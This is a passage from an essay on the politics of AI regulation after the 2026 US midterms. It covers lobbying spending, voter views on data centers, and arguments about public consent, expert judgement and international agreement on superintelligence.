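Companies and investors on both sides of the argument over regulation spent heavily on the November 2026 elections. Donors to Leading the Future, which wants light federal rules, include OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and the investor Marc Andreessen. Public First wants stricter rules. Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026) reports that half of the $80 million Public First had raised came from Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude. Anthropic may sincerely want regulation and may also expect it to hurt competitors.

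The two groups' results, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, were:

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Spent | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Candidates backed for Congress | 48 | 17 |
| Elected | 41 (85%) | 10 (59%) |

Many of Leading the Future's candidates had safe seats and would have won anyway, so its higher success rate doesn't show that its money worked better. The clearest contest between Leading the Future and Public First was a Democratic primary in New York. Alex Bores, who had written the state's AI law, lost even though Public First spent $15 million supporting him and Leading the Future spent $8 million opposing him.

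Politicians also accepted the donors' support without adopting their views. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, who won the election for governor of Florida and came out in favour of state AI laws that the group's donors opposed. By the autumn the groups had largely withdrawn. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) cites an analysis by The Intercept, which found that the two networks had put $50.7 million into primaries but only 5% of their direct spending into contested general elections.

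Voters were more concerned with data centers, the buildings full of computers that run AI. *Voters fiercely reject data centers* (Nazzaro and Frazin) cites an NBC exit poll in which 23% called data centers crucial to their vote for Congress and 33% called them a major factor. The economy, fuel prices, corruption and the state of democracy mattered more. People can call any number of issues "major", so the figures don't mean that 56% would have voted differently without data centers. For example, CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that most Republicans opposed having a data center built nearby, but they still mostly voted Republican.

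Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026) gives better evidence that the issue affected votes. In an August survey of 1,000 adults, 76% of Democrats, 67% of independents and 52% of Republicans opposed data centers in their communities. Of these opponents, 48% planned to vote for a Democrat for the House of Representatives and 25% for a Republican.

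Much of this 23-point lead would exist even if data centers hadn't changed a single vote. Suppose that Democrats and Republicans each make up 40% of the public and independents make up 20%. Democrats would then be

0.4 × 0.76 / (0.4 × 0.76 + 0.2 × 0.67 + 0.4 × 0.52) = 47%

of the opponents, and Republicans 32%. The researchers took party, ideology and demographics into account and still found that opponents were more likely to favour Democrats. But some people may have decided to vote for a Democrat first and then adopted the candidate's view of data centers. The survey can't tell these people apart from those who chose a candidate because of the issue.

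Opposition to data centers is also a poor measure of attitudes toward advanced AI. Among opponents asked for their reasons, 28% mentioned the environment, 15% their quality of life and 10% utility bills. Only 13% expressed broad distrust of AI or the industry. Someone who would welcome superintelligence might still oppose a data center next door because of its noise and water use.

Voters had more direct power over data centers through local ballot measures. Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections* cites a count in which 40 of 41 measures went against the industry, though it notes that trackers' counts differ. Residents may have put such measures on the ballot mainly where opposition was already strong, so the results don't show that American towns in general would vote the same way.

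Public opinion can affect politicians even if it changes few votes. Governor Greg Abbott of Texas wanted his state to be the center of AI development, but as opposition grew, he announced that the state would stop issuing permits for new data centers. He lost to a Democrat who said Abbott hadn't really stopped issuing them. Abbott seems to have changed his policy because he feared losing votes over data centers, whether or not that fear was justified.

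### Why broad support can fail to become law

A politician can lose votes by supporting a law that most voters want. Suppose that 70% of a district wants stricter AI laws, but only 1 in 50 of them would change their vote over the issue. The other 30% opposes stricter laws, and 1 in 20 of them would change their vote. A politician who supports the laws gains 1.4% of the district's votes and loses 1.5%. In a Wisconsin poll before the midterms, people strongly opposed data centers but cared more about the cost of living, immigration and the economy. This suggests that many supporters of AI regulation wouldn't change their vote over it.

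Voters also haven't had an obvious party to choose on AI. Newsmax's *Poll* (2026) reports an NBC News survey from March 2026 in which 20% preferred the Republicans on AI, 19% preferred the Democrats, 33% thought neither was doing a good job and 24% thought they were about the same. Democrats have since campaigned against technology companies, so this may change. But if one party makes AI regulation its cause, supporters of the other may turn against regulation. In the same survey, Republicans were evenly divided on AI, while Democrats viewed it negatively by 56% to 20%.

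Opponents of a law have an easier task than its supporters, because they need to stop it at only one point. In the United States, a bill has to pass the House, usually needs 60 of the 100 votes in the Senate, and can then meet a presidential veto. If it had an independent 80% chance at each of these three stages, its overall chance would be

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 51%

If lobbyists concentrated on the Senate and cut the bill's chance there to 30%, its overall chance would fall to 19%, even if the House and the president stayed as favourable as before. Lobbyists can also offer to let a weaker version pass.

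Competition between governments makes it harder for them to act on public opposition to AI. Analysts quoted by the Free Press Journal expect that if one state blocks data centers, companies may build them in another. The first state would then lose jobs and tax revenue, but its residents would still be exposed to whatever risks the AI creates. Countries face the same problem, and politicians can cite it as a reason not to regulate, whether or not they oppose regulation themselves.

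### Consent from people at risk

How much influence public opinion has doesn't settle how much it should have. One argument for giving it more is that it is wrong to put people in grave danger without their consent, and superintelligence could put everyone in such danger. Hardin quotes Anthony Aguirre, executive director of the Future of Life Institute, as saying that nobody building these systems has been asking humanity for permission.

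It is unclear what would count as permission from humanity. If everyone had to agree, almost nothing dangerous could go ahead. If each person had an independent 99% chance of agreeing, a village of 100 people would be unanimous only 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰), and a town of 1,000 almost never. A majority vote avoids this problem, but the people who lose it haven't consented. In most elections they have a fair chance to win next time and undo the decision, which would be impossible if the decision had led to human extinction.

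This is a reason to require more than a bare majority. The letter's phrase "strong public buy-in" suggests such a requirement, but the letter doesn't set a threshold or specify who should measure public support. If the threshold were two-thirds of American adults, the 66% in the institute's poll who might accept a safe superintelligence would fall just short.

Refusing a technology also affects people who had no say. If superintelligence could have cured a patient's disease, that patient doesn't consent to going without the cure. Supporters of the consent argument can reply that endangering people is worse than failing to help them, just as most of us think endangering someone is worse than refusing to donate a kidney. But a government that bans a technology also stops others from helping.

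The argument depends on the danger being real, but not on whether fear distorts people's judgement. If a patient refuses surgery because she overestimates the danger, her surgeon still isn't allowed to operate. Similarly, if people think the risk of extinction is 15% when it is really 1%, they are badly mistaken, but 1% is still a grave risk and they should still have a say. If the true risk were as small as the risk a careful driver poses to a pedestrian, developers wouldn't need anyone's permission.

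### Leaving the decision to experts

Sunstein's research on fear supports the opposite view, that experts should decide because the public misjudges probabilities. This argument depends directly on the disputed findings about emotion. If public fear of AI turned out to be accurate, the argument would lose its main premise, though experts might still be better at working out the details of a law.

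If public fear is mistaken, that justifies leaving the probabilities to experts, but not the decision about how much risk to accept. Suppose experts established that superintelligence had a 20% chance of causing extinction and would otherwise make everyone ten times richer. In Jones's calculation, people for whom extra wealth loses value slowly as they get richer should accept a risk of up to 28%, while those for whom it loses value quickly should accept no more than 13%. Both groups could believe the experts and still disagree about whether to proceed, because they value extra wealth differently, and experts have no special knowledge of how much people should value it.

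For AI, it isn't clear whom to ask about the probabilities. Hinton and Bengio signed the letter, but Michael Kratsios, director of the White House's science and technology office, had recently dismissed existential risk from AI, according to Transformer.

The nuclear votes can't show whether voters or experts judge such risks better. Chernobyl seemed to prove the Austrians right, but the reactor there had a very different design from the one at Zwentendorf. Sweden has run reactors for decades without a comparable disaster, which seems to prove the experts right. But suppose that Sweden had run 12 reactors for 40 years, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster every year. The chance of getting through all those years without one would still be

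0.999⁴⁸⁰ = 62%

So a risk that most people would call far too high could still produce a good record over 40 years. We would learn even less from the first few years of superintelligence.

Many people are willing to give experts more power. Bryson Gillette asked who should decide whether and how to develop advanced AI, and the most popular answers were international scientific organisations, national regulators and independent scientific organisations. People who knew least about AI's abilities most often chose the companies developing it. A public that asks scientists to decide can also take that power back, but it couldn't do so if scientists held the power because the public was thought too emotional to be trusted.

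The letter on superintelligence would require scientists to agree that superintelligence is safe, and then the public to agree that they want it. This division of tasks is sensible, but it relies on scientists reaching a broad consensus about something they have never seen.

### Whether one country's voters can decide

If American voters banned superintelligence, they could still end up living with it because another country built it. How much their ban would achieve depends on how many countries are able to build it. If five are able to, and each has an independent 50% chance of doing so, the chance that at least one builds it is 97%. A ban in one of those countries lowers that chance only to 94%. If only two countries are able to, the same ban lowers it from 75% to 50%.

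Countries also influence each other's decisions. *Pathways into and out of Nuclear Power in Western Europe* (Kirchhof, 2020) reports that Austria's referendum helped inspire Sweden's. People can also put pressure on a neighbouring country. When Switzerland planned a nuclear plant at Rüthi, a few kilometres from the border, about 20,000 people demonstrated against it on the Austrian side. Bayer writes that the Austrian government felt forced to take a position. A vote against superintelligence could influence other governments in the same way, or it could encourage a rival to hurry and take the lead.

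American superintelligence would affect billions of people who have no vote in the United States. If this means that American voters have no right to forbid it on everyone's behalf, then they have no right to permit it either, and a company in California certainly doesn't. The lack of a vote is therefore a much better argument for an international agreement than for ignoring American voters.

The case for an international agreement on AI holds whether or not fear leads the public to exaggerate the danger. If the public is right, an agreement is more urgent. Even if the public exaggerates, other countries still have a claim to be heard about whatever danger remains, and any country that acts alone still has to consider what its rivals will do.

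### Citizens who advise and legislatures that decide

As a compromise, a citizens' assembly like the one in Belgium could advise a legislature, which would then decide. Voters could remove the legislators if they disliked the decision.

The case for having a group of citizens discuss AI and give advice partly rests on disputed findings about emotion. If fear makes people neglect probabilities, a few weekends of careful discussion might correct the mistake. If emotions express moral judgements, discussion gives an angry person the chance to explain what she thinks is unfair. Both are reasons to organise such a group, but nobody has shown that discussion reliably has either effect when the subject is advanced AI. If it has neither effect, the citizens' advice would be worth much less.

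The case for letting the legislature decide is stronger. Someone has to turn "AI should be safe" into rules about which systems to test, who tests them and what happens when one fails. Voters also need to know whom to blame if the rules are bad. Both are true whether or not the public's fears are justified. But legislators may not know much about AI. In surveys from 2022 and 2023, many local policymakers in the United States said they felt underprepared for AI.

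Whoever writes the question has a lot of power over the advice citizens give. Meta's forum on chatbots assumed that companies would build them. The Swedish ballot on nuclear power assumed that it would end, and let people choose only how. Citizens could avoid these limits if they were free to change the question.

A legislature can also ignore advice it dislikes, and companies that would have lobbied against a law can lobby against the advice instead. The advice would be harder to ignore if legislators promised in advance to vote on each recommendation by a fixed date and publicly explain any rejection. Such promises can matter even when no court can enforce them. All the parties in the Swedish parliament promised to follow the 1980 referendum on nuclear power, and closing the reactors remained official policy for almost 30 years. But a promise shouldn't necessarily last forever. When the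 government abandoned the policy in 2009, no Swede under 46 had been old enough to vote in the referendum.
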